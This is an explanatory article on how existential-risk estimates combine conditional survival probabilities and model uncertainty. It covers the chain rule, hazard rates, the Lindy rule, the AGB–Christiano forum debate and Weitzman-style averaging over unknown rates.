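# Combining conditional survival probabilities and model uncertainty in existential risk estimates

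## How survival is written as a product of conditional probabilities

Researchers who study existential risk try to estimate how likely humanity is to suffer a catastrophe from which it never recovers. They have no past human extinctions to count, so they usually estimate the chance that humanity survives this century, then the chance that it survives the next if it survives this one, and so on, and multiply these chances together. The multiplication is ordinary probability theory, but people disagree about the individual numbers and about how far to trust a model that turns a few guesses into a figure for the next ten thousand years.

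An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the definitions in use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, probably the most cited, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and any drastic, permanent destruction of that life's potential. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defines it more briefly as the "destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves argues that extinction alone is not an adequate definition. Humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so only a premature end is a catastrophe. Some futures without extinction would also be about as bad, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small population permanently at subsistence, or a totalitarian regime with permanent control of the world.

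Many calculations cover only extinction because it is easier to model. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) makes this restriction explicit. The restriction matters when comparing figures. Existential catastrophe includes premature extinction, so a person's estimate of premature extinction should never be higher than their estimate of existential catastrophe.

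### Credence and the chain rule

The probabilities here are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in claims, expressed as probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century many times and count how often humanity survives, so "a 10% chance of extinction by 2100" expresses how strongly someone believes that extinction will happen by then, ideally on good evidence.

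A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. The chain rule connects it to the probability that both are true:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose someone gives humanity an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it does, a 95% chance of surviving the next. The chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The 5% risk in the second century applies only if humanity survives the first, so the chance today of a catastrophe in the second century is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, or 4%. Adding the 20% risk from the first century gives a total risk of 24%, which equals 1 − 0.76.

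The rule extends to any number of periods. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asks what it would take for anything at all to last indefinitely, whether a civilisation or the data on a hard drive. Eubanks writes p₁ for the chance of surviving the first year, p₂ for the chance of surviving the second given survival of the first, and so on, which makes the chance of surviving n years

Pₙ = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

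Each factor is a conditional survival probability, meaning the probability of surviving a period given survival up to its start. The factors can differ. If they all equal the same number below 1, the product falls towards zero over time. Eubanks points out that the chance of surviving forever can stay above zero only if the yearly probabilities rise towards 1.

The formula assumes that failure is permanent. Extinction is permanent, but an existential catastrophe in the wider sense might not be. Greaves describes a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown, and thinks it should still count as an existential catastrophe. If it were overthrown, humanity would have recovered from an existential catastrophe, and a simple product of survival probabilities has no term for recovery.

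### Why the factors must be conditional

If a jar of jelly beans is equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue, the chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is 1/3. The first bean has a 1/3 chance of being blue, and if it is, the whole jar must be blue, so the other 99 factors in the product are all 1. Before anyone has drawn a bean, each of the 100 draws has a 1/3 chance of being blue, but multiplying those probabilities wrongly gives (1/3) to the power 100, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, because it ignores what the first bean reveals about the rest.

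The mistake was to use the probability that the second bean is blue instead of the probability that it is blue given that the first one was, which the chain rule requires. The two are equal only when the draws are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. Suppose a different jar is known to hold equal numbers of the three colours, and the person drawing puts each bean back and shakes the jar. These draws are independent, so (1/3) to the power 100 is correct. Each single draw has the same probability of being blue in both jars, but the probability that all 100 are blue differs by a factor of more than 10⁴⁷.

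Successive centuries are rarely independent in this sense. They share technologies, institutions, and facts that nobody yet knows, such as how easy it is to build a particular weapon. If humanity reaches the year 3000, that will be some evidence that its situation was less dangerous than people feared, and the conditional survival probability for the following century should reflect this. How much difference this makes depends on how uncertain the rate of risk was to begin with.

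The chain rule applies to the steps of an argument as well as to periods of time. Someone can break a prediction of AI catastrophe into a premise chain, a list of steps that must all hold, and multiply together the probabilities of each step given the ones before it. Estimates of existential risk use both kinds of product, and the warning about the jar applies to both. Time is the simpler case, so it comes first.

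### The survival curve and the hazard rate

Dividing time into years or centuries is convenient but not necessary. To treat time as continuous, let T be the moment when catastrophe happens. The survival curve S(t) is the probability that T is later than t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The cumulative risk up to t, which is the probability that catastrophe happens by then, is 1 − S(t). The conditional survival probability for a later time t₁, given survival to t₀, is S(t₁)/S(t₀).

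The hazard rate is the risk of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the standard formal definition. It is the probability that the event falls in a short interval starting at t, given survival up to t, divided by the interval's length, in the limit as that length goes to zero. This equals −S′(t)/S(t), the rate at which the probability of surviving to time t is falling, divided by that probability. Conversely, S(t) equals e raised to minus the total hazard accumulated between 0 and t. This turns the long product of conditional probabilities into a sum in an exponent, which is often easier to think about. For example, two centuries at a hazard of 0.1% a year reduce the chance of survival by the same amount as one century at 0.2%.

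Unlike a probability, a hazard rate can exceed 1, but the two are nearly equal when they are small. A hazard of 0.001 per year gives a 0.09995% risk over the year, while a hazard of 1 per century gives a risk of about 63% over the century.

If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the survival curve is S(t) = exp(−λt). This is the only memoryless survival curve, meaning that the chance of surviving another thousand years, say, doesn't depend on how long humanity has already survived. Radioactive atoms behave the same way, and Ord (2025) explores what follows from this comparison in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. A constant hazard rate implies a half-life, which is the median time remaining from any starting point. Doubling the length of a period squares the chance of surviving it, so something with a 50% chance of surviving one period has a 25% chance of surviving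 two.

### Converting between years, centuries and longer stretches

Estimates of existential risk come in different units, and comparing them means converting. Thorstad calls the risk in a single period the period risk, r_P, and gives the cumulative risk over N periods, when each has the same period risk, as

r_C = 1 − (1 − r_P)ᴺ

The expression in brackets is the conditional survival probability for one period. Raising it to the power N multiplies N equal survival probabilities, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the cumulative risk. If the risk is 20% per century, the cumulative risk over ten centuries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Adding the ten risks would give 200%, but a probability can't exceed 100%.

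Converting the risk over a long period to the risk over a shorter one requires taking a root of the survival probability instead of a power. A risk of 20% per century corresponds to 1 − 0.8^(1/100), or 0.223% a year, slightly more than the 0.2% given by dividing by a hundred. Division is a decent approximation for small risks but badly understates large ones. A 90% risk per century is about 2.3% a year, while division gives 0.9%.

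The same conversion is routine in medicine. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies* converts the incidence of complications over two years into a probability for each yearly cycle of its model. It first calculates the rate, r = −ln(1 − P)/t, where P is the probability over the time t, and then applies P = 1 − e^(−rt) with t set to one year. A complication with a 10% chance over two years would have a rate of 0.053 a year and a yearly probability of 5.1%.

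All of this assumes a constant annual risk. If nearly all the danger in a century with a 20% total risk fell within one decade, 0.223% would be wrong for almost every year, though the century's total would still be right. Extrapolating beyond the original period is less reliable, because an estimate for this century can't be applied to the next one without an assumption about how the two are related.

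### The Stern Review's 0.1% a year

Economists often give less weight to costs and benefits in the distant future, partly because there may be nobody around to experience them. The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change, a 2006 report for the British government, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year for this purpose. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to Thorstad's work, applies that figure to the far future.

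Humanity's yearly survival probability is 0.999. Over a century, the probability of survival is 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905, so the cumulative risk is 9.5%. Over 5,000 years, the probability of survival falls to 0.7%. Over 10,000 years, roughly the time since people began to farm, it is less than 1 in 22,000. The probability halves about every 693 years.

The table compares these figures with results for two other constant rates. One is ten times lower, and the other comes from Ord's 2020 estimate, which Thorstad quotes as 16.6% for this century. Ord's estimate covers existential catastrophe, not just extinction, and applying it to later centuries is purely an arithmetic exercise.

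| Risk per year | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 5,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (16.6% a century) | 83% | 16% | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 76 million |
| 0.1% (Stern Review) | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 1 in 22,100 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

Over one century, the three rates give similar probabilities of survival. Hardly anyone has evidence good enough to distinguish an annual rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, yet over 10,000 years the first makes extinction nearly certain, while the second leaves a better than one in three chance of survival.

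*Extinction risk and longtermism* accepts the century figure as reasonable, if depressing, but finds the other two much too low. That intuition is weak evidence on its own, since people have little feel for what happens over 10,000 years. But the arithmetic is sound, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of its inputs: the 0.1%, the assumption that the rate stays the same, or the assumption that anybody knows it. The essay mostly objects to the last two. It argues that a constant discount rate would suit only someone who was sure that a fixed yearly risk existed.

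Thorstad works backwards from a long future to the risk per century it would require. Bostrom had considered a future in which humanity stays on Earth for another billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in every century, it must be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long. For a 50% chance, it must be about seven in a hundred million.

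## Whether a long product forces an extreme credence somewhere

Thorstad's figures for a billion-year future assume the same risk in every century. The real risk probably varies, but anyone who gives humanity a fair chance of lasting a billion years still has to explain how the survival probabilities for ten million centuries, nearly all below 1, could multiply to anything but a minute number. AGB (2020), a user with a background in finance, pressed this point in *AGB's Quick takes*, a thread on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum.

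AGB was answering the common claim that the future is too uncertain for anyone to be more than 99% confident that humanity won't last a billion years. *The Long-Term Future*, an introduction for people deciding which causes to support, makes this claim, saying that giving civilisation less than a 1% chance of lasting a billion years "seems overconfident". It then multiplies that 1% by a 1% chance of spreading into space afterwards and by a possible duration of 100 trillion years, to get an expected future of 10 billion years. Replacing the first 1% with AGB's figure of 0.001% would reduce the expected future to 10 million years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability of surviving the full billion years.

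### AGB's argument

AGB thinks that extreme confidence is sometimes justified and that very long survival is a natural place for it. Put together from several comments, the argument runs:

1. A person can be extremely confident that a large conjunction, meaning a claim that many things will all happen, is false. The chance that a fair coin lands heads 30 times in a row is about one in a billion.
2. "Humanity survives a billion years" is a large conjunction. Humanity would have to survive a million millennia, one after another.
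3. By the chain rule, the probability of this is the product of a million conditional survival probabilities.
4. Either the product is extremely small, then, or a great many of the factors are extremely close to 1.
5. For the factors to be that close to 1, the risk would have to fall to a tiny level and stay there, and AGB has met only vague arguments that it will.

AGB puts the required annual risk at less than one in a billion. At a constant annual risk of one in a billion, humanity would last a billion years on average.

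Participants in the thread disagree about whether the length of the product is itself a reason to expect a small answer, though none of them disputes the multiplication.

### How close to 1 the factors must be

Let s be the chance of surviving all n periods, which is the product of the n conditional survival probabilities. At least one of these probabilities must be equal to their geometric mean, s^(1/n), or higher, even if the risk varies between periods. If they were all lower, their product would be less than s.

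For a 1% chance of surviving a million millennia, the geometric mean is

0.01^(1/1,000,000) = 0.9999954

so the average hazard is about 4.6 in a million per millennium. Another way to reach this figure is to start from the total hazard over the whole billion years. Since the chance of survival is e raised to minus that total, a 1% chance corresponds to a total of ln(100), or 4.6, which leaves 4.6 in a million for each of the million millennia.

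The total also limits how many dangerous millennia there can be. A millennium with a 0.01% risk adds 0.0001 to it. Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of lasting a billion years can therefore believe in at most about 46,000 millennia with at least that much risk, and the other 95% of the million millennia must each have a survival probability above 99.99%. If every millennium had a survival probability of exactly 99.99%, the chance of lasting a billion years would be 0.9999^1,000,000, which is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even a risk ten times lower is too high to leave a 1% chance. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, which defends the importance of the far future, calculates that a risk of 0.001% per millennium leaves a 0.0045% chance.

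These constraints strongly limit the average risk per century, but they do little to limit the risk in any particular century. If each of the next twenty centuries carried a 20% risk, humanity would have a 1.2% chance of surviving them all. Someone who expected this could still give humanity about a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, provided that almost all the risk then disappeared.

The factors also look more extreme the shorter the periods are. Dividing the same span into a billion years instead of a million millennia lowers the average risk per period to 4.6 in a billion, though nothing about the world has changed.

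### The Lindy calculation

AGB also calculates the chance of surviving a billion years with long periods, using the Lindy rule, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a time T has an even chance of lasting another T. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old, so the rule gives it a 50% chance of surviving the next 10,000 years. If it does, it has a 50% chance of surviving another 20,000, then 50% for the next 40,000, and so on. Civilisation would be 655 million years old after 16 doublings and 1.3 billion after 17. The chance of reaching a billion years is therefore between 1 in 2¹⁶ and 1 in 2¹⁷, or roughly 0.001%.

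*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) gives the same rule as a smooth survival curve. If t₀ is the present age, the chance of reaching a total age t is t₀/t. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old, so its chance of reaching a billion years is 0.001%. The hazard rate on this curve is 1/t, so it falls as civilisation gets older. The chance of surviving the next millennium is 91% now (10,000/11,000), 99.99% at an age of ten million years, and 99.9998% at 500 million years.

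AGB's own pessimistic model has extreme credences in its factors as well as in their product, since about 99% of its million factors are above 99.99%. The product is still tiny, mainly because most of the danger comes early. In the model, civilisation has only a one in a thousand chance of reaching ten million years, the first 1% of the period, and then a one in a hundred chance of surviving the rest.

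The two sides look closer when survival is measured per doubling. A 1% chance of reaching a billion years corresponds to a 76% chance of surviving each doubling, compared with 50% under AGB. Neither figure is extreme, and it's hard to see what evidence could firmly favor one over the other.

The result also depends on the exact form of the rule. Ord points out that some writers state it for the median remaining lifetime and others for the average, and that the two versions are incompatible. He also describes a proposal by the essayist Nassim Taleb, in which a thing's robustness drifts at random until it falls below a fatal threshold. Under this proposal, the median remaining lifetime is three times the present age. The table shows the chance of reaching a billion years under each version, first for civilisation and then for the human species, assuming the species is 200,000 years old.

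| Version of the rule | Chance of reaching age t | Civilisation | Human species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average remaining lifetime equals age | (t₀/t)² | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 25 million |
| Median remaining lifetime equals age | t₀/t | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| Median remaining lifetime is three times age | √(t₀/t) | 0.32% | 1.4% |

The highest of these figures is more than a hundred million times the lowest and is above the 1% that AGB set out to challenge. Ord advises caution in using such curves to estimate very unlikely outcomes, because the Lindy rule may hold only over a limited range of ages. Going from 10,000 years to a billion is a very long extrapolation.

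Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objects more broadly that a rule by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott ignores everything known about a thing except its age. Gott reasoned that people probably don't observe a thing at a special moment in its history, and his rule gives it a 1/(1 + Y) chance of lasting at least another Y times its present age. For civilisation and a further billion years, Y is 100,000 and the chance is again 0.001%. For a woman of 50, the rule gives an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Nobody would accept those odds, because everyone knows more about human lifespans than one woman's age tells them.

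People also know more about civilisation than its age, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. AGB thinks the rule is too generous. An even chance of surviving 10,000 years means a risk of roughly 0.007% a year, and AGB notes that most direct estimates based on known threats are higher and suggest that the risk is rising. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote the longest reply in the thread, thinks the result depends mostly on choosing "civilisation" as the subject. If the subject is intelligent life instead, the relevant timescale is far longer. The extreme case is life as a whole, which is several billion years old. If its age is taken as three billion years, Gott's rule gives it a 75% chance of surviving another billion. Christiano suggests giving some weight to several such categories. The average could then be extremely low only if nearly all the weight went to the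 young categories.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher in the thread, proposes a category between these. Life, multicellular life and sexual selection have all persisted since they appeared, and a civilisation built on information might be next in that series. Max Daniel worries about survivorship bias, since other systems could have appeared and died out without leaving much trace, but guesses that biologists know enough about evolution to rule out a large number of such failures. AGB had not considered intelligent life as a category, and said it was the point in the discussion most likely to change AGB's mind.

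### Extinction is a conjunction too

Christiano's first objection in AGB's thread is that almost any event can be divided into a billion parts. For example, "humanity goes extinct next year" means that Alice dies, Bob dies, and so on through the whole population. If each of eight billion people has a 1% chance of dying next year, multiplying those chances gives a probability with sixteen billion zeros after the decimal point. Nobody should conclude from this that extinction is impossible, because the deaths are not independent. A single pandemic or war could kill a great many people together.

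A common cause, such as very stable institutions or settlements around other stars, could make the survival probability high in every later millennium, just as an all-blue jar of jelly beans makes every draw blue. Christiano concludes that the number of parts doesn't support an extreme probability "without an argument about independence". The main task is therefore to estimate how likely such common causes are.

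The probabilities AGB multiplies in the Lindy calculation are each conditional on survival up to that point, as the chain rule requires. But we can't infer that the product is probably small just because it has a million factors. The Lindy answer is small because the calculation uses 50% at each doubling, and that figure needs a separate defence.

The coin example is open to a similar objection. Daniel points out that if the coin comes from somebody's pocket, the chance of 30 heads depends mostly on the chance that the coin is biased, which is a form of model uncertainty.

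Cotton-Barratt offers a simple population model in which the factors rise towards 1 by themselves. Each individual has a random number of offspring, 1.1 on average, drawn from a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for random counts). A line starting with one individual has a 67% chance of surviving the first generation. If it does, it has a 78% chance of surviving the second, and if it survives that, an 84% chance of surviving the third. As the population grows, it becomes less likely that everyone will fail to reproduce at once. The product of these survival probabilities never falls below about 18%. If the line starts with 100 individuals, the chance that it ever dies out is about 4 in a billion.

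Cotton-Barratt calls the model clearly too optimistic, since a crisis can strike a whole generation together. The model still shows that an infinite product of factors below 1 need not be zero. It also shows that dependence can raise or lower the probability of survival. Compared with the independent case, extinction is more likely when people's fates are linked, and long survival is more likely when good conditions carry over from one century to the next.

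Christiano also applies the trick to whether a safe civilisation is possible. A pessimist can say that safety requires every possible risk to be reducible, which is a long conjunction and so unlikely. An optimist can answer that an irreducible risk would have to defeat every possible strategy for reducing it, which is just as long a conjunction. Christiano calls this a stalemate and thinks it is reason enough to be uncertain.

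### Reliable computers

Christiano considers an analogy with computers the most important argument in the reply. Suppose someone had asked before modern computers existed whether a machine could ever carry out trillions of operations without an error that spoiled the result. The machines of the time made errors fairly often, and a bigger machine has more parts that can fail, including the parts meant to correct the others. If each operation independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of a trillion correct operations is about e^(−1,000,000). Someone who reasoned from this long product would have concluded that a reliable computer was practically impossible.

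Engineers found ways to push the factors towards 1. For example, a machine can perform each operation three times and take the majority answer. With an error rate of one in a million, a machine that performs each operation only once has almost no chance of getting through a trillion operations without an error. With three copies, assuming independent errors and a perfect vote, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a trillion, which raises the chance to 5%. With five copies, the majority is wrong about once in 10¹⁷ operations, and the chance rises to 99.999%.

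This is a good reply to anyone who extrapolates from today's risk per century. A high failure rate now, multiplied over a long time, is weak evidence about what people will manage once they have tried many designs. But engineers can watch a computer fail and build another, and humanity can't try again after extinction. Engineers also know what counts as an error, while nobody may have thought of some of the risks to civilisation. Christiano anticipates the complaint that computers are a favourable case chosen with hindsight, and asks for the typical cases in which this sort of pessimism proved right, but AGB doesn't supply any.

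AGB's doubts are mostly about people. Christiano thinks the main questions are whether a very stable civilisation is possible and whether people will try to build one, and he gives both a fairly high probability. AGB is much more cynical about whether people will try, and keep trying, for so long, and cites the weak response to climate change. Before coming across effective altruism, AGB would have given humanity less than a 50% chance of reaching 2150 and less than 10% of reaching the year 3000. Christiano gives it about a 50% chance of lasting a billion years even if it never leaves Earth. AGB describes the pessimistic figures as a gut response, and Christiano's figure doesn't come from a calculation either, so different arithmetic doesn't explain the gap.

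### Whether 99% is a natural limit

AGB suspects that people choose 99% as the limit of reasonable confidence because they are used to percentages. Someone used to basis points (hundredths of a percent), as financiers are, or to micromorts (one in a million chances of death) might normally use 0.01% or 0.0001% to mean "very unlikely". The choice of unit shouldn't affect anyone's beliefs about the far future.

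Christiano argues that the closer a credence is to 1, the better the argument it needs, and that odds of a hundred to one already need a good one. He denies that this has anything to do with percentages. AGB replies that someone who counted in millionths could say the same about odds of a million to one, and asks what calculation singles out 99%.

Several months later, a commenter called Linch estimated that fairly good forecasters are wrong between 0.1% and 5% of the time when they study a new, well-defined question and become utterly confident of the answer. Linch's own error rate is slightly under 1%, including mistakes such as overlooking the word "not" in the question. Linch also cited *Expert Political Judgement*, a study in which political experts were wrong about 15% of the time when they were utterly confident. By that standard, the reasonable range of credences might be only 10%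 to 90%.

This is a better defence of the 99% limit than Christiano's, because it appeals to how often people are wrong and would work in any unit. Linch still calls it weak, and the rates are partly personal impressions. It also can't be a rule for every credence. Suppose a person keeps all credences between 1% and 99%, including the conditional ones. Over 459 periods, the highest possible chance of survival is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is below 1% and so breaks the rule. A range of 0.01% to 99.99% fails in the same way after about 92,000 periods, far fewer than the million millennia in a billion years. AGB makes this point to Daniel, who agrees that probability theory doesn't forbid extreme credences in general. Linch doesn't follow the limit strictly, and gives less than 0.1% to nuclear war or climate change directly causing human extinction this century.

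### Where the extreme credences go

AGB sums up the dispute by saying that "conjunctions force you to have extreme confidence somewhere, the only question is where." Those who expect a small product are extremely confident about the total. AGB's most charitable reading of Christiano is that the extreme confidence belongs in the individual factors, because a common cause could raise them all together.

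There is much less disagreement about the later factors than this suggests. AGB accepts that a humanity which had already survived 500,000 millennia should have excellent odds of surviving the next one, because its long survival would be overwhelming evidence that it was in a situation where long survival is possible. AGB compares this to people's confidence that they won't die in the next second. Someone with a 1% risk of dying this year has, on average, about a 3 in 10 billion risk of dying in any given second, and hardly anyone finds such an extreme credence strange.

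These extreme credences are all conditional on survival to some distant date, so a person can hold them without being nearly certain today that the risk will ever become so low. Suppose someone gives humanity a 2% chance of reaching a state in which the risk is negligible, a 50% chance of then surviving the billion years, and almost no chance of surviving them otherwise. The total is 1%. The average hazard over the million millennia is still 4.6 in a million per millennium, even though a 2% credence that humanity will become safe is not extreme. However, a 1% chance of surviving a billion years is incompatible with a risk that stays at 0.01% per millennium or more.

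The arithmetic doesn't show which of the two beliefs to give up. In the comments on *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023), a blog post presenting part of Thorstad's paper, Dan Keys asks about the claim that even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years would require an extremely low risk per century. Keys already believes that humanity's chance is better than that. If the required risk is just an average over ten million centuries, this belief implies that the average is low enough. Keys finds it clearer to separate the near future from the later future. For instance, a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and a 0.01% chance of then surviving the rest of the billion would give a one in a million chance overall.

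Thorstad replies that a constant rate can serve as a rough average if the risk varies little between centuries, but misleads if it varies a lot. Thorstad also complains that effective altruists are sometimes very quick to assign probabilities to models, though such assignments are "statements in need of argument". This complaint applies equally to AGB's 50% for each doubling, which comes from a rule of thumb, and to the 76% implied by a 1% chance of surviving a billion years.

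## Averaging over hazard rates that are not known

Someone who doesn't know the hazard rate can assign probabilities to several possible rates, calculate humanity's chance of survival under each, and average the results using those probabilities as weights. Over long periods, this average, called a mixture, usually gives a much higher chance of survival than applying the average rate throughout, because humanity is more likely to last in worlds where the rate was low from the start. Surviving the early periods is therefore evidence that the rate is low, which raises the estimated chance of surviving later ones.

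### The calculation

1. List the possible rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and give each a credence p₁, p₂ and so on. The credences must add up to 1.
2. For each rate, calculate the chance of surviving for a time t. This is e^(−λt), or (1 − r)ᴺ for N centuries with a risk of r each.
3. Multiply each chance by the credence in its rate and add up the results. The total is S(t), the chance of surviving to t.
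4. Divide each term of that sum by the total. The results are the credences that the person should have in each rate if humanity is still there at time t.

Suppose someone has 90% credence that the risk is 10% a century and 10% credence that it is one in a million a century. At the high rate, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. At the low rate it is 99.99%. The average is

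0.9 × 0.0000266 + 0.1 × 0.9999 = 0.100

or 10%, nearly all of it from the low rate. The average of the two rates is 9% a century, and using 9% throughout gives 0.91¹⁰⁰, or 0.008%. That is more than a thousand times lower.

| Centuries survived | Chance of getting this far | Same chance, using 9% throughout | Credence in the low rate by then | Risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 9.0% |
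| 1 | 91% | 91% | 11% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 41% | 39% | 24% | 7.6% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 48% | 5.2% |
| 50 | 10.5% | 0.9% | 96% | 0.44% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 0.008% | 99.98% | 0.0025% |

The two methods give the same result for the first century and nearly the same result over ten centuries. Their results then diverge quickly, because by about century 21 the person should consider the low rate as likely as the high one.

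The mixture follows the chain rule. The last column gives the risk in each century conditional on survival up to then, and multiplying all hundred conditional survival probabilities gives 10%. The other calculation wrongly uses 9% for every century, though that is the conditional risk only for the first.

### Jensen's inequality

Using the average rate can never give too high a chance of survival. Plotted against λ, the curve e^(−λt) bends upwards, and for any such curve the average height at several points is at least the height at the average point. This is Jensen's inequality, and here the proof is short. Let m be the average rate. The curve never drops below its tangent at m, so for every rate λ

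e^(−λt) ≥ e^(−mt) × (1 − t(λ − m))

Now average both sides using the credences. The term with λ − m disappears, because the rates differ from their own average by zero on average. This leaves

average of e^(−λt) ≥ e^(−mt)

The two sides are equal only if t is zero or the person is certain of the rate. The same argument works for (1 − r)ᴺ when N is 2 or more.

Jensen's inequality compares the chance of survival under uncertainty with the chance at the average rate, which can be very different from a person's best guess. Suppose someone's best guess is that the risk is 0.01% a century, which gives a 99.9% chance of surviving ten centuries. If they then give 10% credence to the risk being 10% a century, the chance drops to 93%, because the average rate has risen a hundredfold. The inequality only implies that 93% is higher than the chance would be if the risk were known to equal the new average.

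### Gamma-distributed rates and the Lindy rule

Two possible rates are easy to follow but unrealistic. A common choice for a continuous range is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and gives each rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). The average rate is a/b. Averaging e^(−λt) over this distribution gives

S(t) = (b/(b + t))ᵃ

and a hazard rate of a/(b + t). Updating is simple too. Surviving for a time t multiplies each weight by e^(−λt), which changes b to b + t and leaves a alone. Roughly speaking, the person's credences are those of someone who has watched for b years and seen a catastrophes.

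If a = 1 and b is the time T that has already elapsed, the chance of surviving a further time t is T/(T + t). This chance is one half when t equals T, which is the Lindy rule. For civilisation, T is 10,000 years, so the average rate is 0.01% a year and the chance of lasting another billion years is 0.001%, which is AGB's figure.

The other versions of the rule in the earlier table are also gamma mixtures. Setting a = 2 gives the version in which the average remaining lifetime equals the present age, and a = 1/2 gives the version based on Taleb's proposal. The average rates are 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.005% a year for a = 2, 1 and 1/2. The highest is only four times the lowest, but the chances of lasting a billion years differ by a factor of about 30 million. The chance of lasting that long depends mainly on the credence in very low rates, and in the Lindy version the total credence in annual rates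 below one in a billion is only 0.001%.

Ord derives the Lindy rule differently, starting from a problem that Pierre-Simon Laplace posed in the early nineteenth century. Someone draws n balls from an urn, putting each one back, and all of them are white. If every proportion of black balls was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2), and the median number of further draws before a black one is about n. In continuous time, Ord treats all hazard rates from zero to some maximum K as equally likely. The chance of surviving to time t is then (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which soon approaches 1/(Kt), so each doubling of the time roughly halves it.

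Gamma mixtures also show how extending a one-year forecast of nuclear war to a century can go wrong. Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance of nuclear war in the next year. If the yearly chance were constant and known exactly, the chance of war within a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But the expert would presumably lower the estimate after fifty peaceful years. With a = 1 and b = 100, the first year's risk is still about 1%, but the century's risk is 50%. With a = 0.1 and b = 10, which puts most of the credence on rates far below 1% and some on rates far above it, the first year's risk is again about 1%, but the century's risk is only 21%.

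So a yearly forecast doesn't determine a forecast for the century unless the expert also says how confident they are in it. The coin calculation is nearly right if the yearly forecast is based on a record much longer than the period being forecast. A hundred wars in 10,000 comparable years (a = 100, b = 10,000) would again give 63%. When a forecast for a long period is converted to a short one, assuming a constant known rate understates the first year's risk. A 50% risk over a century means 0.7% a year at a constant known rate, but about 1% in the first year if a = 1.

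### Why the lowest rate dominates

Economists encountered the same mathematics when discounting the distant future. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers a planner who doesn't know what interest rate will apply centuries from now. At an interest rate of r, a dollar received after t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today, which is the discount factor. Weitzman argues that the planner should average the discount factors for the possible rates instead of averaging the rates.

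Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year. A million dollars in 400 years is worth about $18,300 today at 1% and a fifth of a cent at 5%, so the average is about $9,200. Discounting at the average rate of 3% gives only $6. Over longer periods, the value at 5% becomes negligible relative to the value at 1%, and the effective rate, meaning the single rate that would give the average value, falls towards 1%. Weitzman proves that for any list of possible long-run rates, the effective rate tends to the lowest one with nonzero credence, however small that credence is.

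Weitzman's choice of what to average is open to dispute. To estimate how much a dollar invested today will be worth in 400 years, one would instead average e^(rt), and the highest rate would dominate. This ambiguity doesn't arise for survival, because the overall probability of survival is the average of the probabilities under each hazard rate, weighted by the credence in each rate.

Animals and people may discount future rewards in a similar way. If the risk of losing a reward has a known constant rate, the reward's value should fall exponentially with the delay, but people in experiments act as though the rate were lower for longer delays. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) attributes this pattern to uncertainty about a constant rate.

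The effect on practical decisions can be very large. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* compares spending a million dollars on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health in poor countries. The result depends mostly on r, the yearly rate of events that would cancel any lasting difference the money had made. These events include later existential catastrophes, but also the arrival of another civilisation that would have taken humanity's place, which makes r slightly broader than the hazard rate used elsewhere. In a model where civilisation spreads to other stars, with deliberately cautious values for the other parameters, risk reduction is the better use of the money only if r is below about 0.0135% a year.

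At r = 0.1% a year, risk reduction does about 0.03% as much good as public health. At one in a million a year, it does 47 million times as much. Someone with 99.9% credence in the higher rate and 0.1% in the lower has an average rate of 0.0999%, at which public health does far more good. If they instead average the good done under each rate, risk reduction does about 47,000 times as much good as public health. The gap between the two methods is even wider here than for survival alone, because in this model a civilisation that lasts longer also grows.

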